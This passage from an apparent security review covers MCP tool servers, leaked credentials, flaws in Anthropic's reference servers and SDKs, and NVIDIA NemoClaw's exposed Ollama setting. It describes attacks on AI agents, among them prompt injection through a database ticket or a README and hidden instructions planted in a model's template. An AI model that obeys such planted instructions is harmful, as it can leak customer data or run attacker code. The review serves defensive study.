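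If each advisory concerned a different server, the 68 flaws would affect 16% of the servers tested, well above the rates of confirmed flaws in the source-code surveys. Padilla looked for more types of flaw, including predictable or empty tokens, and tested servers that were already open to strangers. One person also made all the final judgements, which Padilla acknowledges could introduce bias. The study's larger counts, such as 38 servers with command injection, come from automated tests whose accuracy nobody has measured.

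### Why servers disappeared within three days

Between the runs of 21 and 24 July, 193 of 464 servers (41.6%) stopped responding as MCP servers. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers put servers online quickly and without a security review.

The figure shows that many servers were short-lived or only intermittently available, but it is little evidence of how carefully anyone built them. Padilla lists ordinary reasons for a server to vanish, such as temporary previews on a hosting platform, automated tests that shut down when they finish, and laptops that go offline. A careful developer might remove a test server after an afternoon. A server may also have moved to another address or come back the next day.

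Some of the loss may come from the scan itself. The 24 July scan found 25 servers that had been absent three days earlier, while 193 others had gone missing. Steady turnover would normally produce more new servers, although these also need time to appear in directories and search engines. Checking the same addresses daily would distinguish deleted servers from those that were briefly unreachable.

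The servers rated critical were less likely to disappear. Nine of 41 (22%) did, compared with 184 of the other 423 (43%). Padilla suggests that people were using them for regular work. If so, the high overall turnover is not very reassuring, because the most dangerous servers tend to stay online. A disappearance also doesn't show that anyone fixed the problem, since the same code can return at a new address. Turnover makes flaws harder to report too, because a server may be gone before its owner receives a warning.

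### The ethics of testing strangers' servers

The owners of these servers had not asked for a security test. Padilla argues that the study was justified because the servers were publicly reachable, he kept no private data, and he reported the flaws before naming the servers. He also limited simultaneous connections and left out tests that could overload a server.

These precautions reduce the risk, but a missing login is often a mistake and doesn't amount to permission. A tester also can't be sure that an unfamiliar tool won't change a record or send a message when given an unexpected input. Censys avoided this risk by reading only the lists of tools and other resources that servers offered, without calling any tools, so it couldn't tell which tools worked.

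Researchers can avoid most of the problem for flaws in open-source packages by running their own copy, as Sun and colleagues did in the source-code survey described earlier. This can confirm a flaw such as an SQL injection without touching anyone's data, but it doesn't show how an owner has configured a particular server.

### How a private experiment becomes a public server

A stdio server can't become public by accident. The risk begins when its author switches to HTTP, for example to use it from a second computer or share it with a colleague. According to Padilla, the one-line command many people use to set up a new server produces an HTTP server with no login. No other study confirms this, but MCP makes login optional, so an author can easily build a working server without it.

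The developer then hosts the server on a service such as Vercel, Railway, Fly.io, Render or Hugging Face Spaces. These services give each project a public web address and, Padilla says, don't require a login. Anyone who finds the address can list the server's tools and call them, even if the developer thinks of it as a personal tool.

Censys found a server called "mac-bridge", apparently on someone's personal computer, that offered a full command shell and clipboard access. Its owner had made it reachable through Tailscale, a service for connecting private devices.

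An obscure address provides little protection because the certificate log that Padilla searched and the directories are all public. In November 2025, mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* described an experiment in which GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, set up decoy tool servers and saw no attacks specific to MCP. By 2026, someone was searching for MCP servers. A researcher writing for SANS, a security training organization, found systematic searches for them in 14 days of logs from one small web host that ran none. The logs don't establish a motive, and some of the searches could have come from surveys like those above.

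Padilla recommends reversing the default so that a new HTTP server requires a login unless its author turns it off. Directories could also show whether each server has a login, and hosting companies could warn customers who publish a tool that runs commands without one. Padilla notes that databases such as Redis and Elasticsearch had the same problem after shipping with network access and no login.

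### NemoClaw's network default

Large companies can make the same mistake as hobbyists. In March 2026, NVIDIA released NemoClaw, which SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* describes as a safer way to run agents such as OpenClaw. NemoClaw puts the agent in a sandbox and can run the language model on the user's machine through Ollama, a popular open-source program. Ollama is a model server rather than an MCP tool server, but its interface also has no login.

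Ollama normally listens only on the host's localhost, which NemoClaw's sandbox can't reach because it runs in a container. According to *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026), NemoClaw solved this by making Ollama listen on 0.0.0.0, which stands for every network interface on the machine.

The change let any device on the same local network use the model server without a login. It also switched off one of Ollama's defences against DNS rebinding by web pages. Ollama normally rejects requests addressed to an unfamiliar host name, but it skips this check when it listens beyond localhost. The remaining check, on the origin of the request, doesn't stop DNS rebinding. Visiting a malicious web page could therefore give an attacker control of the model server.

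During installation, NemoClaw displayed a message that it was using Ollama "on localhost". This was true, but Ollama was also listening on other network interfaces, so users had little chance of noticing the exposure.

Itach and Luz, of the security company Oasis, showed that an attacker could delete models and use the machine's graphics processor. The attacker could also add hidden instructions to a model by changing the template that Ollama uses to turn a conversation into text for the model. Those instructions then applied to every later conversation, even when the agent supplied its own instructions. The sandbox didn't prevent this because the model server was outside it. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* found no reports of real attacks as of the disclosure.

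Doussot (2024), in *Technical Advisory*, had already reported a DNS rebinding flaw in Ollama itself, which Ollama fixed in version 0.1.29. On 31 March 2026, almost five months before the NemoClaw disclosure, fdzdev (2026) proposed returning the setting to localhost in *fix(security): bind Ollama to localhost instead of 0.0.0.0*, citing both local-network access and DNS rebinding. Meanwhile, Ollama's own NemoClaw guide gave the open setting as an example for users who run Ollama in a container or in WSL2, the Linux environment inside Windows.

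### Which NemoClaw versions are fixed

NVIDIA announced the flaw, CVE-2026-65105, and its fix on 25 August 2026. The flaw is a missing authentication vulnerability with a CVSS score of 8.1. According to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026), NVIDIA lists Linux versions up to and including 0.0.25 as affected, but also associates the fix with 0.0.25. Users of 0.0.25 therefore can't tell from the version number alone whether their copy is safe. ClawBeat's *Finding Nemo(Claw)* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a news article, gives 0.0.35 as the fixed version for macOS and Linux and reports that Windows was still unpatched on 25 August.

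The CVSS score of 8.1 leaves out part of the damage. Itach and Luz altered a model, but the CVE record, as reproduced in stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw*, rates the effect on integrity (whether an attacker can alter data) as "none". A "high" rating would raise the score to 8.8 under the CVSS 3.1 formula.

NVIDIA's *Use a Local Inference Server*, a guide for version 0.0.35, describes the repaired design for macOS and Linux. Ollama again listens only on localhost, and the sandbox reaches it through a proxy, an intermediary program that requires a random token. In that version, listing the installed models still required no token. On Windows, the options to install or restart Ollama still opened it to every network interface, without the proxy.

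NVIDIA has since fixed the Windows version too. NVIDIA's current guide, *Set Up Ollama*, states that both Windows options now restrict Ollama to localhost, and its *Prepare a Windows Machine to Install NemoClaw* warns users not to restore the old setting by hand. NemoClaw also sends a test request with an untrusted host name and rejects any Ollama server that accepts the request. On macOS and Linux, the proxy now requires the token for every request.

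The Windows fix arrived somewhere between version 0.0.35 and version 0.0.138, the latest listed in NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, so Windows users are safest updating to 0.0.138. An update closes the network access but doesn't necessarily undo changes to a model, so anyone who ran an exposed version should also replace their models with clean copies.

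## Passwords and keys in copied configuration files

Most tool servers need secrets to reach the user's accounts, such as a database password or an API key, a string of characters that identifies an account to an online service. For *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, Skverer (2025) had a language model read the README files (introductory instructions) of 5,205 tool-server repositories. About 88% mentioned credentials. About 53% relied on fixed API keys or access tokens, which usually work until someone cancels them, and only 8.5% used OAuth. The model couldn't classify another 26.4%. Skverer, who works for the security company Astrix, warns that the model may have misjudged the 88%, since a README can mention credentials in passing.

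### From the setup guide to a public repository

A local tool server is added to a runtime through an entry in the runtime's configuration file. The entry can include arguments for the server and environment variables, which are named values that the runtime passes to the server. Setup guides provide a ready-made entry with a placeholder for the key. The user copies the entry and replaces the placeholder with a real key.

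GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) gives examples from popular guides. A guide for the design program Figma puts the key among the server's arguments, and guides for PostgreSQL databases include the username and password in the database address. A tutorial by RapidDev recommends the block of environment variables as "the correct and secure way" to pass a key. This is safer than writing the key into the server's source code, which the tutorial warns against, but the key is still in a file that the user may publish.

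Many people publish these files on purpose. HostTracker explains that Claude Code's project file is meant to go into the shared repository so that the whole team gets the same tools. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) found MCP configuration in 1,063 of 2,660 public agent setups (40%), although they searched mainly where people advertise such setups. If one of these files contains a real key, publishing the file exposes the key.

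Some published examples contain working keys. The directory mcp.so displays configuration examples for its servers. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) searched 5,659 of these examples and found nine GitHub tokens. They tested each token by using it to request information about their own GitHub account, and GitHub accepted five in July 2025. The test didn't show what else the tokens allowed, but one with write access would let a thief alter the owner's tool server. Li and Gao reported the tokens to mcp.so and got no reply. When they collected the examples again, they found only one token, which had expired.

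The owner of an exposed key has to cancel it with the service that issued it, because deleting it from the file neither disables it nor removes every copy. Git, the version-control program behind GitHub, keeps earlier versions of every file, and other users may have made their own copies of the repository, called forks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, found that keys developers had removed from skills remained in more than 50 independent forks. Many owners don't cancel exposed keys. GitGuardian retested secrets of all kinds that had worked in 2022 and found that over 64% still worked in January 2026.

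### GitGuardian's count of leaked secrets

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, monitors new public code on GitHub. It found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files during 2025, with a peak in August. Of these, 2,117 (8.8%) were valid, meaning they worked when detected. GitGuardian says it tests this with live checks.

The five leading types made up about two thirds of the valid secrets, according to GitGuardian:

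| Type of secret | Share of valid secrets | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Google API key | 19.2% | 406 |
| PostgreSQL connection string | 14% | 296 |
| Firecrawl API key (web scraping) | 11.9% | 252 |
| Perplexity API key (AI search) | 11.2% | 237 |
| Brave Search API key | 11% | 233 |

The last three types account for about 720 secrets, which a thief could use mainly to run up the owner's bill or exhaust a quota. The roughly 300 database strings are more serious, because each may let a stranger read or change everything in a database. The chart behind the 14% figure covers only valid secrets in MCP files, though GitGuardian presents the figure as a share of all secrets in those files.

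The 2,117 valid secrets are a minimum, because some of the other 21,891 were of types that GitGuardian can't test, such as passwords for private systems, while others no longer worked. Its filters also discard ambiguous strings and repositories with abnormal numbers of leaks, which probably removes a few real secrets along with the false alarms. But a valid secret may open only a test account, and GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of valid secrets of all kinds carry little risk.

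The count also excludes secrets in private repositories, in chat messages and on users' own computers. Because GitGuardian counted secrets rather than files, its figures don't measure the share of MCP users who leaked one.

MCP files account for less than 0.1% of the 28.65 million new secrets that GitGuardian found on public GitHub in 2025. Developers were accidentally publishing secrets on GitHub long before MCP existed. In 2019, *How Bad Can It Git* reported leaked secrets in more than 100,000 repositories.

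### Why a .env file is only slightly safer

Many guides instead recommend a .env file, a plain text file of names and values that a program loads as environment variables when it starts. For Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, Oliveira and Fiser examined the code and documentation of 19,402 tool servers and found that 9,294 (48%) recommended using one. The usual alternative was to put the key directly into the configuration file.

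Oliveira and Fiser consider both methods insecure. Both leave keys in plain text and tend to collect the keys for several services in one place, so someone who steals one file can access all of those services. Attackers already search the internet for exposed .env files. A malicious package on the user's machine can read a .env file as easily as a configuration file.

A .env file does separate the keys from the other settings, so a team can share the configuration and tell Git to ignore that file. This prevents the accidental publication that GitGuardian counted, if someone adds the ignore rule before the first upload.

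### How runtimes and servers have stored keys

In April 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed how MCP software stored credentials on disk. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* describes three cases of the same class of flaw, plaintext storage with loose file permissions:

- **Claude Desktop.** On macOS, Anthropic's desktop application created its configuration file with permissions that let any user or program on the computer read it, including any keys inside.
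- **Cursor and Windsurf.** These AI code editors saved conversations in files with the same permissions. Some users had typed keys into the chat because a tool called Superargs collected them that way.
- **A community server for Figma.** The server saved the user's token in a file that other accounts could read and, with some system settings, change. An attacker who replaced the token could make the victim save private designs to the attacker's account.

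Trail of Bits recommends using the operating system's encrypted credential store, such as the keychain on macOS. Until developers adopt it, users can tighten the file permissions by hand. This stops other accounts on the machine from reading the files, but not malware running under the user's own account.

Some tools have improved since then. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, can now ask for a key instead of reading it from the file, and Claude Code can fill in a key from an environment variable. Zhou and colleagues found that OAuth is also common among servers on the internet. Claude Desktop was slower to change. Oliveira and Fiser tried to make its configuration refer to a key in the system's credential store, but found no function for doing so. None of the later surveys retested the file permissions.

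Storing a key safely doesn't help if the server then reveals it. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, used static analysis on 10,655 tool servers and found that 1,317 (12.4%) could pass sensitive data to a log, a tool result or an outside service. These are possible routes in the code, not observed leaks. The cause is often a debugging message that the author forgot to remove, or an error report that includes the whole request. A key in a tool result may reach the company that runs the model. Server authors can close these routes by removing secrets from logs, errors and results.

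### Why maintainers still show a pasted key

Trail of Bits acknowledges that many tool servers require long-lived keys because the service they connect to doesn't support OAuth. If the service does support OAuth, the maintainer has more to build, because a server with several users must manage a separate token for each one.

A secrets manager is a program that stores keys in encrypted form and releases them on request. If a guide starts with one, beginners have to set up a second system before they have seen the first one work, and some will give up. Skverer's article announced a free tool that fetches keys from a secrets manager, but at release the tool supported only Amazon's, so a hobbyist would have needed an Amazon cloud account to protect a single search key with it.

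Maintainers also write one guide for many runtimes, which handle secrets differently, and pasting the key into the configuration file avoids these differences. In *Secure secret handing for MCPs*, Piotr_Olchawa asked on Cursor's forum how to keep a GitHub token out of the configuration file, as his company's security team required. He had tried VS Code's method, in which the editor prompts for the key, but according to the reply, Cursor silently ignored that part of the file. In *Is there a way to retrieve secrets*, Adrian reported on a Google forum that references to environment variables worked in Gemini CLI but apparently not in Antigravity, although both are Google products.

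These reasons justify keeping the first example simple, but not leaving out a warning. A guide needs only one sentence, and no extra software, to tell users to keep the file out of Git or to choose a key with few permissions.

### Safer patterns and their costs

Projects have adopted several ways to keep keys out of shared files:

| Pattern | Where the secret is | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
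| Example file and ignore rule | In a private plaintext copy | Each person fills in a copy and has to keep it out of Git |
| Reference to a variable | In the computer's environment | Each person sets the variable on every machine |
| Prompt for the key | In the runtime's own storage | The shared file works only in runtimes with this feature |
| Wrapper script | In a keychain or secrets manager | Another program to install, trust and maintain |
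| OAuth login | In a token that the service issues | A browser login, if both the service and the server support it |

The first pattern combines an ignore rule with an example file that contains no secrets, and it needs no new software. A community server's guide on Glama uses this pattern.

Variable references suit teams because everyone can share the same file, which is why Cursor users asked for the feature in *Resolve local environment variables in MCP server definitions*. Forgetting to set a variable can cause a confusing failure, however. HostTracker explains that Claude Code still loads the server and sends the variable's name in place of the key. Older files may also stay unsafe. For example, the community runtime open-agent-tools-coder added references but still accepts pasted tokens so that existing configurations keep working.

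Prompts are easier for beginners. HashiCorp's *Run the Vault MCP server with Docker* gives VS Code users a configuration that prompts them for the token, so the file they copy never needs to contain it. But according to VS Code's *MCP configuration reference*, a second format, designed to work across Microsoft's Copilot tools, can't use prompts or the editor's secret storage.

A wrapper script works with almost any runtime because it starts the server itself. Oliveira and Fiser wrote one that reads keys from the system keychain, but the setup needed two scripts, a container and a modified copy of the configuration. In *How to use environment variables in mcp.json*, a Cursor user objected that every team member would have to keep a personal version of such a script.

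OAuth removes the long-lived key, and Trail of Bits considers it easier for users than editing a file. The server still has to protect the tokens, and a hosting company that stores credentials for many customers becomes a valuable target. GitGuardian found a path traversal flaw in the build system of Smithery, a directory that also hosts tool servers. The flaw exposed a token with excessive permissions, which allowed an attacker to run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and reach the keys of thousands of customers. Besides fixing the path check, a host can reduce such damage by limiting each token to one task.

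Most of these patterns keep the key from being published but don't protect it from the agent. Oliveira and Fiser's wrapper, for example, still passes the key to the server as an environment variable. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) lists secrets readable by the agent and other programs on the machine as a separate class of failure, because anyone who obtains one can use it from anywhere. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) proposes a vault that keeps keys out of the model's text.

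Without such a system, users can still limit the damage by choosing a read-only key, setting a spending limit where the service offers one, and replacing keys regularly. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) suggests replacing them every few months, or immediately after a suspected leak. It also recommends running the agent under a separate user account, so that an attacker who gets in through the agent can reach only that account's files.

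## Flaws in Anthropic's example servers and software kits

When Anthropic published MCP, it also published reference servers and software development kits (SDKs). The reference servers are example tool servers for common jobs, such as querying a database or managing source code. The SDKs are libraries that handle the protocol, so developers of servers and runtimes don't have to write that part. Developers copy the examples and build on the SDKs, so a flaw in this code can spread well beyond the people who install it directly.

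### An unsafe query in the SQLite server

On 11 June 2025, a security company privately told Anthropic about an SQL injection flaw in its reference server for SQLite, a small database program that keeps a whole database in one file. According to Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent*, the server pasted unchecked input into the text of queries before running them.

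Trend Micro illustrates the effect with an imaginary support desk, where an agent reads customers' tickets from the database. A customer should control only the text of their own ticket, but the flaw could let an attacker write text that creates another ticket containing instructions for the agent. If the agent followed them and had an email tool, it could send customer data to the attacker.

In their later sweep for the same company, Oliveira and Fiser rejected some reports of SQL injection because the server already let its caller write to the database. That reasoning doesn't apply here because the customer isn't the caller, and the flaw gives the customer a power that only the agent should have.

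Trend Micro's suggested patch lets the caller pass values separately from the query, which is the usual fix. But the caller still writes the query and can leave the list of values empty, so the protection depends on the model putting the customer's text in that list. The patch also rejects any query that contains a semicolon, which separates SQL statements. Trend Micro further advises checking table names against a fixed list.

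Anthropic declined to fix the server, replying that an archived demonstration was "out of scope". It had archived the code on 29 May, 13 days before the report. Trend Micro acknowledges that Anthropic had clearly labelled the server as a reference implementation, not production software.

By then, GitHub users had forked the repository more than 5,000 times. Trend Micro infers that the unpatched code is now inside thousands of agents, but nobody has counted those agents. Anthropic kept its reference servers in one repository, and GitHub counts forks of the whole repository, so many forks may have been made for servers other than the SQLite one. People also fork a repository to propose a change or keep a copy, without running the code.

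Datadog Security Labs' *MCP Vulnerability Case Study* (2025) describes an SQL injection flaw in Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL. The server was supposed to allow only reading, but the flaw let a caller run any SQL statement. Anthropic retired the server on 10 July 2025, but in August its npm package still had 21,000 downloads a week, and its Docker image had another 1,000. Automated builds account for some of these downloads, so the figures don't give the number of users, but they do show that archiving a package doesn't stop people from fetching it.

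Other developers fixed both servers in their own forks. Zed Industries, which makes a code editor, fixed the PostgreSQL flaw in version 0.1.4 of its fork. A patch for Anthropic's version also existed, but Anthropic hadn't released it when Datadog wrote. A volunteer announced a fork of the SQLite server on Cursor's forum, in *SQLite MCP Server (Upgraded)*. Its version of 21 September 2025 passes query values separately from the SQL and includes tests for SQL injection. These fixes help only people who learn about the forks and switch to them.

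### Three flaws in the Git server

Anthropic's reference server for Git lets an agent read and change a software project's history. Unlike the SQLite server, it was still maintained when the security company Cyata found three flaws in it. The details below come from GitLab's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) and *CVE-2025-68145* (2025).

| Advisory | Class | Cause | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
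| CVE-2025-68143 | Missing path check | The tool for creating repositories accepted any folder | The server's other Git tools could then work on that folder | Version 2025.9.25 removed the tool |
| CVE-2025-68144 | Argument injection | The server passed text from the caller to Git, which could read it as an option | A caller could overwrite files | Version 2025.12.18 rejects text that looks like an option and checks that it names a real point in the project's history |
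| CVE-2025-68145 | Path traversal | The server never compared the requested path with the folder the user had chosen | A caller could reach other repositories on the machine | Version 2025.12.18 works out where both paths really lead, then compares them |

The path traversal flaw affected the more careful users, who had set the option meant to confine the server to one repository. They had reason to think the server couldn't reach the rest of the disk, but the option had no effect on later tool calls.

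Argument injection is closely related to command injection. The attacker can't choose which program runs but can change what it does by adding options. Starting the program directly, without the shell, doesn't prevent this, because Git itself interprets the options. The server has to check each value before passing it to Git.

An attacker could exploit all three flaws by prompt injection, for example through a project's README file. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic's Official Git MCP Server* adds that an attacker could run code if the agent also had a tool for writing files, as most coding agents did. On their own, the flaws let an attacker delete files or load them into the model's conversation, but not receive them directly.

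Cyata first reported the missing path checks on 24 June 2025. That report contained two of the three flaws that later received CVE numbers, but it was closed the next day as "informative", a label for reports that need no action. On 6 July, Cyata submitted a second report that included the argument injection and a way to run code. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July, accepted it on 10 September, and committed the last fix on 17 December, 176 days after the first report. Anthropic seems to have changed its decision because the second report proved that the flaws could do more damage.

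SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026) says the server is meant to show developers how to expose Git repositories safely. Developers who modeled their own servers on it before the fixes would have copied its practice of accepting paths without checking them, and updating Anthropic's package doesn't fix their code.

### A testing tool that any website could reach

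The MCP Inspector, whose flaw CVE-2025-49596 was mentioned earlier, consists of a page in the developer's browser and a proxy on the same machine that starts the tool server under test. According to GitLab, the proxy didn't require the page to authenticate itself, so other senders could also make it start programs. NIST, the US standards agency, lists the flaw as missing authentication.

*Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (Lumelsky, 2025) describes a flaw that let attackers run code on a developer's machine. The developer only had to visit a malicious website while the Inspector was running. The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.4. Version 0.14.1 fixed it by adding authentication to the proxy, according to Zealynx's *CVE-2025-49596*. The advisory appeared on 13 June 2025 (CIRCL's *GHSA-7f8r-222p-6f5g*, 2025), two weeks before Lumelsky published the details.

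The Inspector and NemoClaw's model server, described earlier, both relied on the mistaken assumption that only the user's own programs can reach a service on the user's machine. The Inspector's flaw was more dangerous because its proxy is designed to start other programs. The official kits can also start other programs, which led to a larger dispute in 2026.

### How the kits start a local server

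For a stdio server, the developer gives the kit the name of a program and its arguments. The kit starts the program and waits for it to respond as a tool server. If the program is not a tool server, the kit returns an error, but by then the program has already run.

In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this a "critical, systemic vulnerability" in Anthropic's kits for every supported programming language. The behaviour itself isn't disputed, and ARMO, another security vendor, describes it the same way and calls the research real.

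The kit becomes dangerous when an outsider can influence which program it starts. LangFlow, an open-source tool owned by IBM, let users enter the program's name on a settings page and gave a session token to any visitor, so anyone who could reach the page could take over the machine. OX Security found more than 915 LangFlow installations on the internet, although its makers intended it for local use. OX reported the flaw on 11 January 2026 and first got a direct acknowledgement on 18 March.

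The interface of Letta AI, a hosted platform for agents, offered only connections to web-based tool servers, but Letta's backend also accepted a stdio configuration from any logged-in user who altered the request. A server-side check would have prevented this.

In the code editor Windsurf, the agent itself could edit the configuration file, so a prompt injection could add a tool server that started immediately (CVE-2026-30615). OX describes this as a "zero-click" attack, but in its demonstration the victim had first copied a prompt from the attacker's website. OX also lists Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI as vulnerable, though in those programs the user must take some action for the attack to work.

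OX advises developers to block outside input to these settings or limit it to a choice among preset commands, and to run the application in a sandbox. For the many products without a patch, it recommends keeping user input away from them or switching them off. OX's table of ten affected products marks three as patched (LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT), six as reported and one as having a warning. SecurityWeek's *'By Design' Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports that more than ten high and critical vulnerabilities were patched, which the table doesn't support. The table also gives Bisheng and Jaaz the same CVE number, so its "10 CVEs" are nine different numbers.

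### What OX counted and what it estimated

The headlines about the report mostly used its largest number, which is also its least certain.

| Figure | What it describes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Live platforms on which OX ran commands | Direct tests |
| Over 7,000 | Servers reachable from the internet | A search with Shodan |
| Over 200 | Open-source projects affected | OX's count |
| Over 150 million | Downloads of affected packages | Download statistics |
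| Up to 200,000 | Vulnerable installations in total | Extrapolation from the servers found |

flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes his own security gateway, gives the exact result of the search as 7,374 servers and calls them all confirmed as vulnerable. A Shodan search can show that a machine appears to run a certain program. It can't show whether a login or a local setting would stop the attack, and OX itself reports running commands on only six platforms.

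OX Security's estimate of 200,000 servers is about 27 times the number of exposed servers found. The news report *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* explains that OX extrapolated the figure from those exposed servers, but the headline states it as fact. OX wrote "up to 200,000" in April, but a later OX summary says "200K+ exposed servers", which turns an upper estimate into a minimum.

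The first count by Censys found 12,520 MCP services. That number is only roughly comparable with the 200,000 vulnerable installations, because Censys looked for programs that answer MCP messages, and an application can start local tool servers without answering such messages itself. But if 200,000 vulnerable installations do exist, most are probably on private networks, where a stranger can't reach them directly.

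The figure of 150 million downloads includes double counting. The blog post lists 73 million for Anthropic's Python kit, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, which add up to 152 million. LiteLLM and FastMCP depend on the kit, so one installation can add to two of these totals. Also, most programs that use the kit never let an outsider choose what the kit starts.

### The case for changing the kit

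OX asked Anthropic to change the kits instead of leaving each project to protect itself. It suggested that developers list the permitted commands in advance and let users choose only from those. Alternatively, a developer who wanted to allow any command would have to switch on a "dangerous mode" explicitly. OX also proposed in the blog post that the kits start only programs described in a manifest, a fixed declaration of what a server needs. OX argues that one such change would protect every project built on the kits.

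OX's best evidence is that so many teams made the same mistake. The kit did not warn developers that a settings field could run any program on the machine, and the error message after a failed start could suggest that nothing had happened. The Flowise team, which makes a tool for building agents, saw the danger, so it accepted only certain programs and removed special characters from the input. OX got past this filter in one step because one of the accepted programs could itself run other commands. If every project has to write its own filter, many will have such gaps.

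### Anthropic's reply

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. In the reply quoted in the blog post, Anthropic called the behaviour an explicit part of how stdio servers work and added, "we believe that this design does represent a secure default." According to OX, Anthropic also said that developers are responsible for checking the input. It declined to change the protocol.

The security policy of the Model Context Protocol project explains this position. A local server often has the same privileges as the runtime, so a malicious server can already run any code once someone has started it, and a malicious runtime already controls the server. There is therefore no security boundary between the two programs for a check in the kit to enforce. The policy adds that the stdio connection "is not a sandbox", and that anyone who runs servers with reduced privileges has to enforce that restriction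 themselves.

On this view, the kit's function is like those most programming languages already have for starting other programs, and the fault belongs to the application that lets a stranger fill in the program's name. The maintainers of LangChain and FastMCP, two popular libraries, gave OX similar answers. Cursor's makers replied that a user must approve changes to the configuration file. SecurityWeek points out that GitHub's own installation withstood OX's tests, so an application can control what it starts without any change to the kit.

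The Flowise case also counts against OX's proposal to put a list of permitted programs in the official kit. That list would have the same weakness as Flowise's, because many tool servers start through general-purpose launchers that can run almost anything. Banning the launchers would break those servers. A list of complete commands, including their arguments, would be much safer, but it would prevent users from adding servers that the developer hadn't foreseen, which some of these products are meant to allow.

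OX's claim of instant protection is therefore too strong. Projects would have to update the kit first, and the downloads of the retired PostgreSQL server show how long old code stays in use. A "dangerous mode" setting wouldn't block an attack in an application that had turned it on, but it would warn developers while they were writing the risky line. Anthropic is right that the kit can't determine which commands an application should allow, but that isn't a reason to omit the warning.

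### What a beginner has to know

Copying the basic example from a kit doesn't create this problem, because the example names a fixed program in the code. OX labels that as the intended use. The risk arises when a developer takes an ordinary next step, such as adding a settings page where other people can connect their own tool servers.

Under Anthropic's position, the beginner has to realize that this page lets visitors run programs on the machine, and has to restrict it without help from the kit. With OX's changes, the kit would block the command or require an explicit setting, so the beginner would at least find out about the risk. Some beginners would copy the setting from a forum answer to clear the error and be no safer than before.

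Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* describes the reference servers as educational examples, not production-ready solutions, and offers no bounties for flaws in them. A beginner should therefore study the code and write a safer version. But people can install a reference server like any other, by adding a short entry to the runtime's configuration, without opening the repository where the notice appears. Beginners who do read the code may not know enough to see which protections are missing.

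How much security an example should provide depends on how much work it would take. Separating the values from a database query takes about a line of code and teaches the right habit, as does comparing a path with the permitted folder. Leaving out these safeguards makes an example worse even as a lesson. But only the developer of the finished application knows enough about it to decide which programs a runtime may start.

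### What has changed since April 2026

After OX's first report, but before OX published, Anthropic updated its security guidance to recommend using stdio adapters with caution. The update did not change the code, according to both SecurityWeek and the blog post.

The next revision of the protocol came out on 28 July 2026. It removed sessions from Streamable HTTP, the method for web-based servers, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Vaughan (2026), writing about the draft in June, said in *The MCP 2026-07-28 Release Candidate* that "nothing changes operationally" for local servers. A runtime still starts the command named in its configuration.

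The current Model Context Protocol security guidance describes stdio as "not inherently vulnerable". It makes an exception for designs like the Inspector's, where a proxy starts servers on behalf of a web page, and recommends a sandbox and logging for them. It also recommends, but does not require, a sandbox for ordinary local servers. The approval screen required for one-click installation helps when an attacker tries to add a server to someone's editor, but it doesn't protect a public web application like LangFlow, where the attacker fills in the form.

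Anthropic donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed*. A wider group therefore now decides on changes to the standard. The Model Context Protocol site lists the isolation of stdio processes among the topics that the project's security group shares with the group responsible for connections.

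The NSA warned in May 2026 that many popular MCP servers, including some that work with databases and files, no longer have active maintainers. It recommends choosing supported projects and giving new ones the strictest code review available. Hobbyists who can't review code can still check whether a server's repository is archived before copying its configuration.

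## How copied skills and settings carry flaws to new owners

Developers share skills mainly by copying folders between repositories, so a flawed skill can spread much as a flawed example server does. For *GitSkills*, Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026) collected 3.8 million SKILL.md files from 282,200 public GitHub repositories in July 2026. The files contained 1.88 million different texts, so 50.5% were byte-for-byte repeats of another file. This count misses copies that someone has edited.

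### Finding edited copies

In *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a detector called SkillReuse to find edited copies as well. They downloaded skills listed in the SkillsMP registry, removed nearly empty files and compared 137,470 skills. For each pair, SkillReuse separately scores the similarity of the metadata at the top of SKILL.md, the prose instructions and the code. It combines these scores with a comparison of the full text and layout to estimate the probability that the two skills are clones.

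"Clone" here means only that the contents are closely similar. It doesn't establish who copied from whom, or rule out that two people wrote similar skills independently. Zhu and colleagues distinguish four types:

| Type | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Almost nothing | A GitHub user's copy of Anthropic's skill for Word documents has the same 20,056 characters |
| II | Labels or names | A copy of a skill for making animated GIFs adds one line, a category, to a file of about 17,000 characters |
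| III | Part of the content | A copy of a spreadsheet skill adds about 2,700 characters and leaves the original workflow unchanged |
| IV | Most of the form, but not the purpose | A copy of a skill for testing websites moves all 26 blocks of code into other files and replaces the instructions with links |

Type II also covers renaming inside code. In an artificial example, Zhu and colleagues changed only the name of an imported module. In the Type IV example, a tool that compared only code would find no overlap, although the original author's name is still in the copy.

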